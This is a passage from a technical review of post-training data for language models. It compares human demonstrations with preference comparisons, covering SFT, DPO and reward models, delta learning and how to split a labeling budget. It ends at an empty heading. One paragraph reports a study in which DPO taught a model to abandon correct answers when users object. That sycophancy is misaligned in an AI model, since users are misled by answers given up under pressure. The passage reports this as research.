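These findings weaken the ceiling argument but don't refute it. A chess position has a limited number of moves, so players' votes can accumulate on the best one. Good answers to an open-ended prompt can use very different words, which splits the vote. A labeling project may also have too few independent writers. The five busiest WebGPT contractors provided about half of the data, and all the contractors worked from the same detailed instructions.

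### Learning to judge and learning to write

The value of a comparison also depends on the training method. DPO and reward-model training can start from the same comparisons, and training a reward model first can lose information about the labelers' choices but can't add any. The policy's new answers add no human judgments, because the reward model scores them. Even so, training a reward model first often gives better results. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) try to explain why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Their experiments test two ways of using comparisons, so they don't directly show whether comparisons are better than demonstrations.

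They first prove that the two routes lead to the same policy under idealized conditions. The main condition is that the policy and the reward model can represent exactly the same set of scoring rules. The proof also assumes that both kinds of training find the exact optimum.

The researchers then tested the routes on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one policy with DPO on a fixed set of human comparisons. For the other route, they trained a reward model on the same set, generated 25 summaries per prompt, and ran DPO on the summaries the reward model ranked highest and lowest. Both routes started from the same SFT model and took the same number of training steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the reward-model route's win rate was a fairly steady 10 to 12 points higher as they varied the number of human comparisons. A round of the reward-model route also improved a policy already trained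 with ordinary DPO, without new human labels.

Swamy and colleagues attribute the difference to a generation–verification gap, meaning that a good answer is easier to recognize than to produce. In their maze example, a reward model can learn that routes which reach the goal without crossing a wall are better than all others, but learning a policy directly from comparisons requires data that show the best direction at every square. They argue that training a reward model first finds a simple rule for judging answers, so reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do well under simple rules, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

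They tested the explanation by removing the gap. In one test, the model wrote two-word summaries, which are about as easy to produce as to judge. In the other, they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a measure of how far a summary's words match those of a reference text in the same order. A model that can apply this measure must know the reference text, so it could simply copy it. Further training with a reward model gained about 1 point at most in the first test and nothing in the second, as the explanation predicts. The explanation also fits the finding that reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good at picking its best summaries as reward models the same size as the policy.

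*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges part of this account. The log-ratio that DPO uses as a score usually ranks answers less accurately than a separate reward model. One proposed reason is that a DPO model has to learn to write good answers in order to rank them.

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to rank correct answers above incorrect ones without learning to generate them. They demonstrate this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. In tests, a model trained with DPO ranked correct routes above incorrect ones 99.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than a separate reward model did, but it never generated a correct route.

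They trace the poorer ranking to the DPO score's reliance on particular words. In one experiment, models learned to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the separate reward models still ranked all of them correctly, while the DPO scores were right only about 2 percent of the time. In larger tests, the DPO scores also did worse than the reward models on paraphrased and translated answers, but as well or better on new subjects.

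This counts against Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why DPO ranks answers less well, but not against the idea that judging is easier to learn than writing. The Hamiltonian model is an extreme example of the difference between judging and writing. It would have been hard to improve with reinforcement learning, since there were no correct routes to reinforce.

Whether the reward-model route beats DPO depends on which model is too limited. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the reward-model route does better when the reward model can represent the true scores but the policy can't represent the best behavior. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does better.

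They also construct a task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect labelers' preferences. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO's term is about 14 times larger, ignoring constants. The reward model's guarantee requires a method that is hard to compute, and the practical alternative has a weaker guarantee. In an experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the reward model's advantage over DPO at ranking answers appeared as the number of comparisons fell, so it may matter most to developers with small budgets.

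*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) reports a theorem by Setlur and colleagues that bears more directly on demonstrations. When experts solve the same problem in many different ways, a model that imitates $n$ of their solutions has a shortfall that shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. With a verifier, which scores proposed solutions, the shortfall shrinks as $1/n$. Four times as much data would therefore halve the imitator's shortfall at best, but quarter the shortfall with a verifier. This is a more formal version of the wording problem, because the imitator has to learn the experts' varied ways of reaching a solution, while the verifier only has to recognize success. The theorem does not give a rate for comparisons, because the verifier scores solutions one at a time.

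A verifier also has to be capable enough for the task. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to judge its own mathematical answers. The model had limited success as a judge, and training against its scores did not improve the policy. The main experiments used a judge with 32 billion parameters.

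## With labelers or texts held fixed, which kind of data gives the better model?

In most tests that held either the labelers or the training texts fixed, comparisons improved a model more than additional demonstrations did once the model could do the task reasonably well. Without such a control, a model may do better after training on comparisons only because more careful people made them.

OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts had this weakness. Stiennon and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on comparisons gave much better summaries than SFT, and that labelers preferred them to the human-written ones. But the SFT model learned from TL;DRs, the short summaries that Reddit users attach to their own posts, while trained labelers made the comparisons. As Wu and colleagues point out, TL;DRs are often poor summaries, and Stiennon's team did not try SFT on a similar number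 of good ones.

### The same labelers writing and judging

Wu and colleagues removed this difference by having the same trained labelers write the demonstrations and make the comparisons. They trained a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to summarize short book passages. They first used SFT to train three separate models, on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. For each of the two models trained on fewer demonstrations, they then collected about as many comparisons as it had demonstrations, trained a reward model and ran one round of reinforcement learning.

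The model did about as well with 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons as with 10,000 demonstrations alone. It did clearly better with 10,000 of each than with 20,000 demonstrations alone. The table converts these counts into hours, using the researchers' times of 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 2.3 minutes per comparison.

| Demonstrations + comparisons | Hours | Demonstrations only | Hours | Better summaries |
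|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 + 5,000 | 730 | 10,000 | 1,080 | About equal |
| 10,000 + 10,000 | 1,470 | 20,000 | 2,170 | Demonstrations + comparisons |

In both rows, the mixture took about a third less labeling time. A developer who already had 10,000 demonstrations would have needed another 1,080 hours to double them. Spending 380 hours on comparisons instead would have improved the model more, so the number of bits in a label is a poor guide to how much it improves the model.

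To make the test fair to SFT, the researchers had labelers rate summaries sampled at several temperatures and used the best setting for the SFT model. They also told labelers to judge each summary by how well it used its length, so a model couldn't win just by writing more. Length had been a significant confounder in the 2020 project.

Labelers compared fresh answers from the same SFT model that reinforcement learning would then improve, which is the best case for comparison data. Every model also started with at least 5,000 demonstrations, so the experiment can't show how well comparisons work without them, and it covers only one task and one model size. On whole books, reinforcement learning also beat SFT, by a wider margin for the 175-billion-parameter model than for the smaller one, but the reinforcement learning models had trained on many more labels than the SFT models.

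### WebGPT and the importance of a well-tuned baseline

WebGPT provides a less controlled test. Nakano and colleagues collected demonstrations and comparisons from the same pool of contractors and gave them similar criteria for writing and judging answers. However, they added the comparisons to the demonstrations without also training a model on extra demonstrations that cost the same amount.

Their largest model had 175 billion parameters. They ran SFT on most of their roughly 6,200 demonstrations and trained the final reward model on about 16,000 comparisons. With best-of-64, labelers preferred the model's answers to the SFT model's alone 68 percent of the time, and to the demonstrators' own answers 56 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning helped less, with labelers preferring the resulting model's answers to the SFT model's 58 percent of the time. Combining it with best-of-64 gave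 little or no further benefit.

Part of the best-of-64 advantage came from extra computation, since the model could browse the web 64 times for each question. The reward model was also trained mainly on answers from SFT and best-of-n models, which may have made its scores less reliable during reinforcement learning.

The gap between SFT and reinforcement learning was originally much larger. Nakano and colleagues closed much of it just by tuning the SFT model's sampling temperature and the number of training passes through the demonstrations. Researchers commonly stop SFT when the loss on held-out demonstrations reaches its minimum, but the answers' reward-model scores usually kept improving after that point. Researchers who stop there may therefore compare preference optimization with an undertrained SFT model and exaggerate the value of comparisons. The tuning relied on human evaluations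 and reward-model scores, so comparisons contributed some of even the SFT model's quality.

The researchers also found that doubling the demonstrations raised the score a separate reward model gave the SFT model's answers by about 0.13 points. Labelers should prefer an answer with a lead of that size about 53 percent of the time. Doubling the comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy at predicting labelers' choices by about 1.8 percent.

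These two figures are not directly comparable, because the 0.13 points measure the quality of the policy's answers, while the 1.8 percent measures the quality of the reward model. How much a better reward model improves the answers depends on how hard the developer optimizes against its scores and where it still makes mistakes. A best-of-1 model, for example, would gain nothing from a perfect reward model, because it has no alternatives to choose from. The two doublings would also take different amounts of time. At the average labeling speeds, another 6,200 demonstrations would take 1,550 hours, and another 16,000 comparisons would take 2,700.

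The figure for demonstrations does allow a rough estimate of the result of the experiment that Nakano and colleagues didn't run. In 2,700 hours, their contractors could have written about 10,700 more demonstrations, for a total of about 2.7 times the original number. If each doubling continued to add 0.13 points, the answers would have gained 0.19 points, and labelers would have preferred them to the original SFT model's answers about 55 percent of the time. That is well below the 68 percent for best-of-64, but too close to the 58 percent for reinforcement learning to tell which is better from this estimate.

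### The same answers as demonstrations and in pairs

Another fair test keeps the texts the same. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used one set of answers both as SFT targets and as the preferred halves of pairs for DPO. They started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of model-written answers ranked by quality, and removed all answers from models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. The remaining answers were weaker than those the two Llama models in the experiment could already write.

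SFT on the preferred answers lowered the 3B model's average on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0. DPO, which also used the rejected answers, raised it from 57.8 to 59.0. For the 8B model, SFT lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1, and DPO raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. Geng and colleagues argue that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, which they call the delta, even when both answers are worse than its own.

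To isolate the effect, they counted the bold section headings in each answer, a number that has little to do with quality. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average.

| Training | Headings per answer afterward |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO on pairs with 3 headings each | 6.1 |

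SFT moved the model toward the number of headings in the examples. DPO moved it in the preferred direction far beyond any example, until nearly every word was a heading. A preference pair shows the model only which direction is better, without the target that a demonstration provides. This is useful when the model is already better than the examples, but it also means preference optimization can take a superficial feature to an extreme.

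In a more realistic test, training the 8B model to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model raised its average slightly, to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 63.2, so the gain depended on which answer was preferred.

The researchers also prove that the method can work for a simple classifier. A classifier here is a direction $\theta$ in a space with $d$ dimensions, and it is more accurate the closer it points to the correct direction $\theta^*$. Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, label each data point, and training pushes the student toward the labels of $\theta_c$ and away from those of $\theta_r$. On average, this moves the student along

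$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

$\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the cosines of the angles that the two teachers and the student make with $\theta^*$. If $\theta_c$ is the better teacher, $v$ has a positive component $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$ along $\theta^*$, however bad both teachers are. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. In high dimensions, random errors rarely align with the student's, so they do little harm if training stops early enough. For a student with 80 percent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 percent, at least 90 percent of possible teacher pairs improve the student once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

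The useful signal is proportional to $(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)$, so it weakens as the student improves. With the same teachers, it is about 14 times weaker for a student with 95 percent accuracy than for one with 80 percent. Preference pairs therefore also have diminishing returns, at least in this simple model.

The largest experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 after SFT but before preference optimization. For each of about 265,000 prompts, the researchers marked an answer from Qwen 2.5 3B as preferred to one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without checking which was better. DPO on these pairs raised the model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 pairs, which came from much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgments, raised it to 63.0.

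However, Qwen 3B outscored Tülu on a test of competition mathematics, 63.1 to 31.2, so some of the preferred answers may have been good examples in their own right. Pairs from the still weaker Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B provide a stricter test. The preferred model's average was 11.4 points below Tülu's, and DPO still gained 2.1 points.

None of these experiments used new human labels, so they don't show what people's comparisons are worth per hour. DPO also used two answers per prompt, while SFT used only one. The extra answer costs almost nothing when a model writes it, but a developer who hired people to write both would pay much more.

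### Later tests of delta learning

Two later papers found the same pattern on other tasks. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the reasoning model Nemotron-8B on solutions to mathematics problems. SFT on solutions from a weaker model, s1-7B, made Nemotron-8B worse. DPO with these solutions as the preferred responses and s1-3B's as the rejected ones improved it about as much as DPO on checked solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. SFT on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions also helped, as expected when the examples are better than the model's own solutions.

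*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer questions by searching for information over several steps. It scored them by F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The table shows these results beside the UltraFeedback ones, with each model's score before training and after each use of the same preferred answers.

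| Model and measure | Before | SFT | Preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, benchmark average (Geng and colleagues) | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, benchmark average (Geng and colleagues) | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, search F1 (Sun and colleagues) | 50.7 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
| Tülu3-8B, search F1 (Sun and colleagues) | 48.7 | 43.8 | 51.3 |

The search results come from combining preference pairs with imitation. In early trials, DPO reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97 to 83 percent. Sun and colleagues switched to ORPO, which adds imitation of the preferred answer to the preference loss, and the share returned to 97 percent. Imitating the weaker model's answers helped preserve the format when combined with preferences, although it hurt when used alone.

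It is less clear what the models learn from the pairs. Lee and colleagues also ran DPO on pairs of solutions by a single model and varied which ones were correct. Nemotron-8B improved at mathematics even when trained to prefer an incorrect solution to a correct one. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters as well as the final answer. But incorrect solutions should usually have worse reasoning too, so the quality of the preferred reasoning doesn't easily explain this gain.

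The most direct challenge to delta learning comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. If one model always writes the preferred answer and another always writes the rejected one, any difference in their habits predicts the label. Suppose a stylistic feature, such as bullet points, appears in a fraction $p_c$ of the preferred model's answers and $p_r$ of the other's. A program that looks only at this feature can identify the preferred answer with accuracy

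$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If 80 percent of one model's answers and 30 percent of the other's had bullet points, the program would be right 75 percent of the time by checking only for bullet points. More data from the same two models would not remove this shortcut.

Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on preference pairs whose answers came from many models and whose labels came from a machine judge. Its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. When they replaced the answers with ones from only two models, the score fell by 0.1 points on average across several such model pairs. Drawing answers from more models recovered part of the difference for most of the models they tested, even without a judge.

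This finding weakens the case for labeling answers by model size, but it isn't evidence for demonstrations, since both datasets consisted of pairs. It also matters less for comparisons like those of Wu and colleagues, where both answers came from the same policy, so a stylistic habit can predict the label only if labelers tend to prefer or dislike it.

Pairs can also pass on differences that nobody intended to teach. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7B version of Olmo 3, an open model, the rate rose from 12 percent after SFT to 32 percent after DPO. SFT on the same preferred answers produced less than half that increase. In about half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected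 answer from a small one. The large model gave in 22.5 times as often as the small one. When the researchers reversed the labels on these pairs and trained on them alone, the rate dropped to 0.6 percent.

### When more demonstrations stop helping

The value of demonstrations depends on how good they are compared with the model's own answers. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Tülu-3-8B-SFT on answers from Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than Tülu, and the stronger that model was, the more SFT helped. With DPO, the benefit of improving the preferred answers leveled off once they were about as good as Tülu's own.

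DPO with preferred answers from the 3B model gained more than SFT on answers from the 72B model. The comparison somewhat favors DPO, because the researchers reported the best of several datasets for each preferred model. Tülu had also already undergone SFT on strong answers, including human-written ones, so further SFT had less room to improve it.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues instead that DPO is fundamentally limited by the quality of the preferred answers, and that the quality of the rejected ones matters less. Geng and colleagues' results partly support this, since they also saw smaller gains when the preferred answers were much worse than Tülu's. The two views differ on whether a model can become better than the answers it learns to prefer, and the experiments with weak answers show that it can.

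*Olmo 3* (2025) reports the same result from a full-scale project. Further SFT on reasoning by Qwen3 32B made the project's reasoning model worse, which the developers took as a sign that it had little left to learn from imitation. The same reasoning became useful again when they paired it with much worse answers in preference comparisons.

In these tests, the benefit of adding more data shrinks sooner for demonstrations than for comparisons. Wu and colleagues saw this between 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations, but that range is not a reliable guide for a developer today. Their results and those for WebGPT are the only ones here that use human labels, and both come from GPT-3 models of 2021. Current models start out much more capable, so demonstrations from ordinary labelers may stop helping sooner, while experts who can still write better answers than the model may still be worth paying.

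## How should a budget be divided between the two?

In experiments with budgets of several thousand labels or more, it generally worked best to buy some demonstrations first and spend much of the rest on comparisons. With a few hundred labels, demonstrations alone worked best. A wide range of splits comes within several percent of the best score, but leaving out demonstrations can lower the score substantially.

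Let $Q(n_D, n_C)$ be the quality of a model trained on $n_D$ demonstrations and $n_C$ comparisons. If quality changes smoothly and the best split includes both kinds of label, then at that split

$$\frac{1}{c_D}\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial n_D} = \frac{1}{c_C}\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial n_C}.$$

At the best split, another dollar would improve the model equally whether it bought demonstrations or comparisons. If a dollar of comparisons would improve the model more, the developer should move money from demonstrations to comparisons. Nobody knows in advance how model quality, $Q$, depends on the split, so researchers estimate it by training many models on different splits.

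### Results at different budgets

Raghavendra and colleagues did more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs on Llama and Qwen base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The runs covered four tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school math problems. For each task, they simulated budgets of 100 to 20,000 labels by drawing examples from datasets. They used 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 percent of the examples for SFT and the rest for DPO. Because they divided each budget by number of examples, the main results assume that both kinds of label cost the same.

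Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. As the budget grew, the best splits tended to have a higher share of comparisons. On summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a 25 percent SFT share did about as well as 20,000 with a 75 percent share. The larger dataset had 12 times as many demonstrations (15,000 against 1,250) and a third more comparisons (5,000 against 3,750), so most of the extra demonstrations must have added very little. The pattern was similar when DPO was replaced with KTO, which learns from single answers marked as good or bad.

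Comparisons helped less in mathematics, where even the best split did only modestly better than SFT alone. The mathematics demonstrations came from only about 7,500 problems, so a dataset of 15,000 demonstrations would have to include multiple solutions to many of them, which may have made the extra demonstrations less useful.

The quality of the demonstrations may also have favored comparisons. For summarization, SFT used a filtered version of the Reddit TL;DRs, which Wu and colleagues had criticized as often poor summaries. For helpfulness, the "demonstrations" were the highest-rated of the available answers, so selecting them already required ratings. GPT-4o produced the mathematics labels and also judged the finished models' summaries and helpfulness. It may have preferred answers that resembled its own.

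These experiments therefore only simulate buying annotations. Raghavendra's team used the same fixed set of preference pairs for every model on a task, which made the runs easier to compare but may have understated the value of fresh comparisons.

### The cold start

Preference optimization often works poorly on a base model that has had no SFT, a problem known as a cold start. Raghavendra and colleagues found that DPO without SFT improved the smaller models little or not at all on any task. The larger models eventually improved at summarization and instruction following, but only modestly at mathematics.

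The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with 10,000 examples and SFT shares of 10, 1 and 0 percent. In mathematics, using up to a tenth of the budget for SFT improved results by 15 to 20 percent over using preference comparisons alone. Instruction following improved more gradually as the SFT share rose.

One of the test problems shows the difference. Two pairs of high heels together cost five dollars less than a pair of boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The table gives each model's response to this problem and average response length on 50 test problems.

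| Training | Average length in characters | Response to the boots problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 289 | $200, with no working |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 426 | Clear steps, but subtracts the $5 and gets $94 |
| 10,000 comparisons | 568 | Sets up wrong equations and repeats one without reaching an answer |
| 1,000 demonstrations + 9,000 comparisons | 446 | Clear steps and the correct answer, $104 |

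The training solutions averaged 457 characters. Training on comparisons alone made the model write more, but much of the extra text was rambling. The researchers checked the 50 responses by hand and found that this model sometimes reasoned in steps but did not learn the required format. After SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, it followed the format much more reliably, and the comparisons could then improve its solutions.

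The researchers attribute the cold start to DPO's use of the starting model as a reference. DPO discourages large departures from that model's behavior, and the base model often answered mathematics problems with a word or phrase instead of a step-by-step solution. Lowering $\beta$ to weaken this constraint slightly improved the comparison-only model's mathematics. Running SFT first removes more of the problem because the reference model then already writes step-by-step solutions.

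The way the team made the mathematics pairs may be another cause. Both answers in each pair came from a Llama model already trained on 1,000 demonstrations, so in many pairs both answers probably followed the required format. Such a pair can teach a model which worked solution is better, but it does little to make the model start writing them, because DPO doesn't have to make either answer more likely. The comparison-only training also depended on demonstrations, because the model that generated the pairs had been trained on them.

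Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward can have a cold start for a different reason. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified model that is rewarded only if it gets all $T$ steps of a task right. If it gets each step right with probability $P$, it earns the reward with probability $P^T$. At 60 percent accuracy per step, it would complete a ten-step task only 0.6 percent of the time and would rarely have a success to learn from. If SFT raised its accuracy to 90 percent per step, it would succeed 35 percent of the time.

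### How much does the exact share matter?

The results above show which splits did best, but not how much a developer would lose by choosing a different one. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, address this by looking for a range of good SFT shares. Write $s$ for the SFT share, $P(s)$ for the resulting model's score and $\varepsilon$ for the proportion of the best score that the developer is willing to lose. The near-optimal region is

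$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \left\{\, s \in [0,1] : P(s) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{s'} P(s') \,\right\}.$$

Suppose models trained with SFT shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent have invented scores of 60, 74, 80, 77 and 70. With a 10 percent tolerance, a model must score at least 72, so the near-optimal region runs from 25 to 75 percent, half of all possible shares. With a 5 percent tolerance, the minimum is 76 and the region runs only from 50 to 75 percent.

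Wang and colleagues tested the same four tasks and five shares on Llama and Qwen models, with budgets of up to 15,000 examples. They based their main analysis on budgets of at least 5,000 because results at smaller budgets were noisy. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the near-optimal region at 10 percent tolerance covered 55 to 75 percent of possible shares on most tasks. Testing nine shares instead of five on mathematics and summarization gave similar results.

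A 10 percent tolerance is generous, however, because it applies to the model's whole score rather than to its improvement from training. On helpfulness, Qwen2.5 7B scored about 2.0 before training and about 2.3 afterward at the larger budgets. A model would count as near-optimal at 2.07, with less than a quarter of that improvement. The researchers acknowledge that the near-optimal region may be wide in this case partly because none of the splits helped much. Under the same tolerance, preference optimization would have looked optional in Geng and colleagues' largest experiment, since Tülu's score before DPO was already 90 percent of its score afterward.

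The automatic measures may also hide differences between splits. Wang and colleagues scored summaries with ROUGE-L, using a summary that labelers had preferred as the reference, so a good summary in different words could score badly. For helpfulness, they used a reward model built on GPT-2 Large, which is much older than the models whose responses it scored.

### Do the results carry over to larger models?

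The near-optimal region generally became wider as models grew, partly because Wang and colleagues defined it using a margin of 10 percent of the score. That margin is 4 points at a score of 40 and 8 points at a score of 80, so when a larger model scores higher, its splits can differ by more points and still count as near-optimal. When the researchers used the same margin in points for every model size, the widening mostly remained for Qwen but weakened for Llama. In mathematics, Llama's region became narrower with size.

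There is better evidence that the region stays in about the same place for larger models. Shares that were near-optimal for a small model usually remained so for a larger one in the same family, including a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model tested on mathematics and instruction following. The single best share carried over less reliably. Both budget studies used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters instead of the whole model, and neither tested models as large as those at leading companies.

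Wang and colleagues also ran experiments with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in place of DPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how each scores relative to the others. The scores came from automatic checks for mathematics and instruction following, ROUGE-L for summaries and a reward model for helpfulness. The near-optimal regions behaved much as they had with DPO, though with more noise, especially on helpfulness. But these runs split the budget between demonstrations and automatically scored prompts, so they can't show how many comparisons to buy from people.

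The best split may also depend on how much the model's future tasks differ from its training data. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict how genetic variants lead to disease. Over 16 passes through the demonstrations, one model's accuracy on familiar molecular networks rose from about 68 to 90 percent. Its accuracy on unfamiliar networks peaked at about 73 percent after two to four passes, then fell to 68 percent by the 32nd. Reinforcement learning with task rewards improved accuracy on both. With a fixed training budget, brief SFT followed by more reinforcement learning gave the best balance between familiar and unfamiliar networks.

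The decline on unfamiliar networks came from repeating the same demonstrations. In a test with proteins, a single pass through more demonstrations improved performance on both familiar and unfamiliar species. The decline is therefore more a reason to avoid overtraining on demonstrations than a reason to buy fewer of them. Wang and colleagues also drew their training and test data from the same tasks, and they say it is unknown whether their near-optimal regions hold when the tasks differ.

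### A small loss in quality can be worth a lot of data

In the two budget studies, Raghavendra's team found that a good split could perform as well as a poor split that used four times as much data, while Wang's team found that most splits came within 10 percent of the best score. These findings can both be true because a model's performance usually rises slowly as its training data grows, so even a fourfold difference in data may change the score only slightly.

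Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured this rise for SFT. They found that a model's score $P$ followed a power law in the number of demonstrations $D$:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. A larger $b$ means a flatter curve. A developer who wants to make up for losing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the score must multiply the data by $(1-\varepsilon)^{-b}$. The table applies this to the values of $b$ for Llama 3 8B.

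| Task and training data | $b$ | Score with a quarter of the data | Data needed to make up a 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 7.66 | 83% of the full score | 2.2 times as much |
| Instruction following, data close to the test | 11.90 | 89% of the full score | 3.5 times as much |
| Instruction following, general data | 21.12 | 94% of the full score | 9.3 times as much |

If models trained on a 75 percent SFT share follow similar curves, a model that needs four times as much data would score about 6 to 17 percent lower at the same budget. Only some of those losses fall within a 10 percent tolerance. The calculation is approximate because the power law describes SFT alone, on models from 2024, and a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons may follow a different curve.

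Which figure matters more depends on the developer's aim. A developer who must reach a certain score could save thousands of labels by choosing a good split. One with a fixed budget would lose at most a modest part of the score by choosing any split in the near-optimal region. That loss may still be important, because a model that falls from 90 to 81 percent correct loses a tenth of its score but makes almost twice as many mistakes.

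### Dividing $10,000

Suppose a developer has $10,000 to spend, and demonstrations cost $5 each and comparisons $1 each. A 25 percent SFT share could be a share of the money or of the examples. If it is a share of the money, the developer spends $2,500 on 500 demonstrations and $7,500 on 7,500 comparisons. If it is a share of the examples, the developer buys three comparisons for every demonstration, at $8 per set, so the budget covers 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons.

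To convert between the two, write $s_n$ for the SFT share in examples, $s_m$ for the share in money and $\rho = c_D/c_C$ for the price ratio. Then

$$s_m = \frac{\rho\, s_n}{\rho\, s_n + 1 - s_n}.$$

At a price ratio of 5, a share of 25 percent in examples is 62.5 percent in money.

| Demonstrations | Comparisons | SFT share in money | SFT share in examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
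| 1,250 | 3,750 | 62.5% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 17% |
| 500 | 7,500 | 25% | 6% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

A developer who made demonstrations 25 percent of the examples, as in the main results of Raghavendra and colleagues, would spend most of the money on them. Compared with spending 25 percent of the money on demonstrations, this split buys 750 more demonstrations but 3,750 fewer comparisons. The cheaper comparisons are, the more of them the developer gives up for each extra demonstration. The results assume equal prices, so they don't show that this split is the best way to spend the $10,000.

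Raghavendra's team examined this trade-off on mathematics and instruction following, simulating demonstration-to-comparison price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. After some initial SFT, spending more on comparisons was better at most of these ratios. Spending heavily on demonstrations was worthwhile only at small budgets or when demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. The team varied the prices of the labels but not their quality, whereas in practice a developer who pays more for a specialist's answer expects it to be better.

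Wang and colleagues tested price ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10 with DPO, measuring SFT shares as percentages of the budget. They left out the 0 percent share because it consistently did worse. The range of near-optimal shares generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive. The conversion formula may explain this. At a ratio of 10, budget shares of 25, 50 and 75 percent are only 3, 9 and 23 percent of examples, so all three mixes consist mainly of comparisons.

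How the budget was split mattered much more when a comparison cost twice as much as a demonstration. Wang and colleagues tested this ratio on mathematics because DPO takes two to three times as much computing time per example as SFT. With a 10 percent tolerance, the near-optimal region for Llama shrank to a single tested split at 1 billion parameters and covered only a quarter of the range of splits at 8 billion. Human labeling can produce the same cost ratio, for example if three WebGPT labelers judge each pair.

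### Choosing a share with a small model

How well an even split worked varied by task and model. Wang and colleagues found that on helpfulness with Llama models, it came within 5 percent of the best score in only 20 percent of cases. On instruction following, it did so in 40 percent of cases for Llama and 60 percent for Qwen2.5. Across these three settings, it came within 10 percent of the best score in 70 to 100 percent of cases.

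They recommend testing the shares on a small model instead. The developer trains the smallest model in a family on each of the five shares, with the full planned budget, and keeps the shares that score within 5 or 10 percent of the best. The developer then uses the midpoint of that range for the larger model. In the researchers' own data, this method gave a near-optimal share in 94.3 percent of cases at 5 percent tolerance and 97.1 percent at 10 percent tolerance. Five runs on a 1-billion-parameter model with 10,000 examples cost about $2 in computing, the same as one run on an 8-billion-parameter model.

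This saves computation but not labels. Testing a 100 percent share requires a full budget's worth of demonstrations, and testing a 0 percent share requires a full budget's worth of comparisons. The developer with $10,000 would need 2,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons, which would cost $20,000, twice the budget. The researchers avoided this problem because they already had both datasets. A developer could run the test on public or machine-made labels, but the best share might be different for the labels the developer plans to buy.

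### A statistical approach

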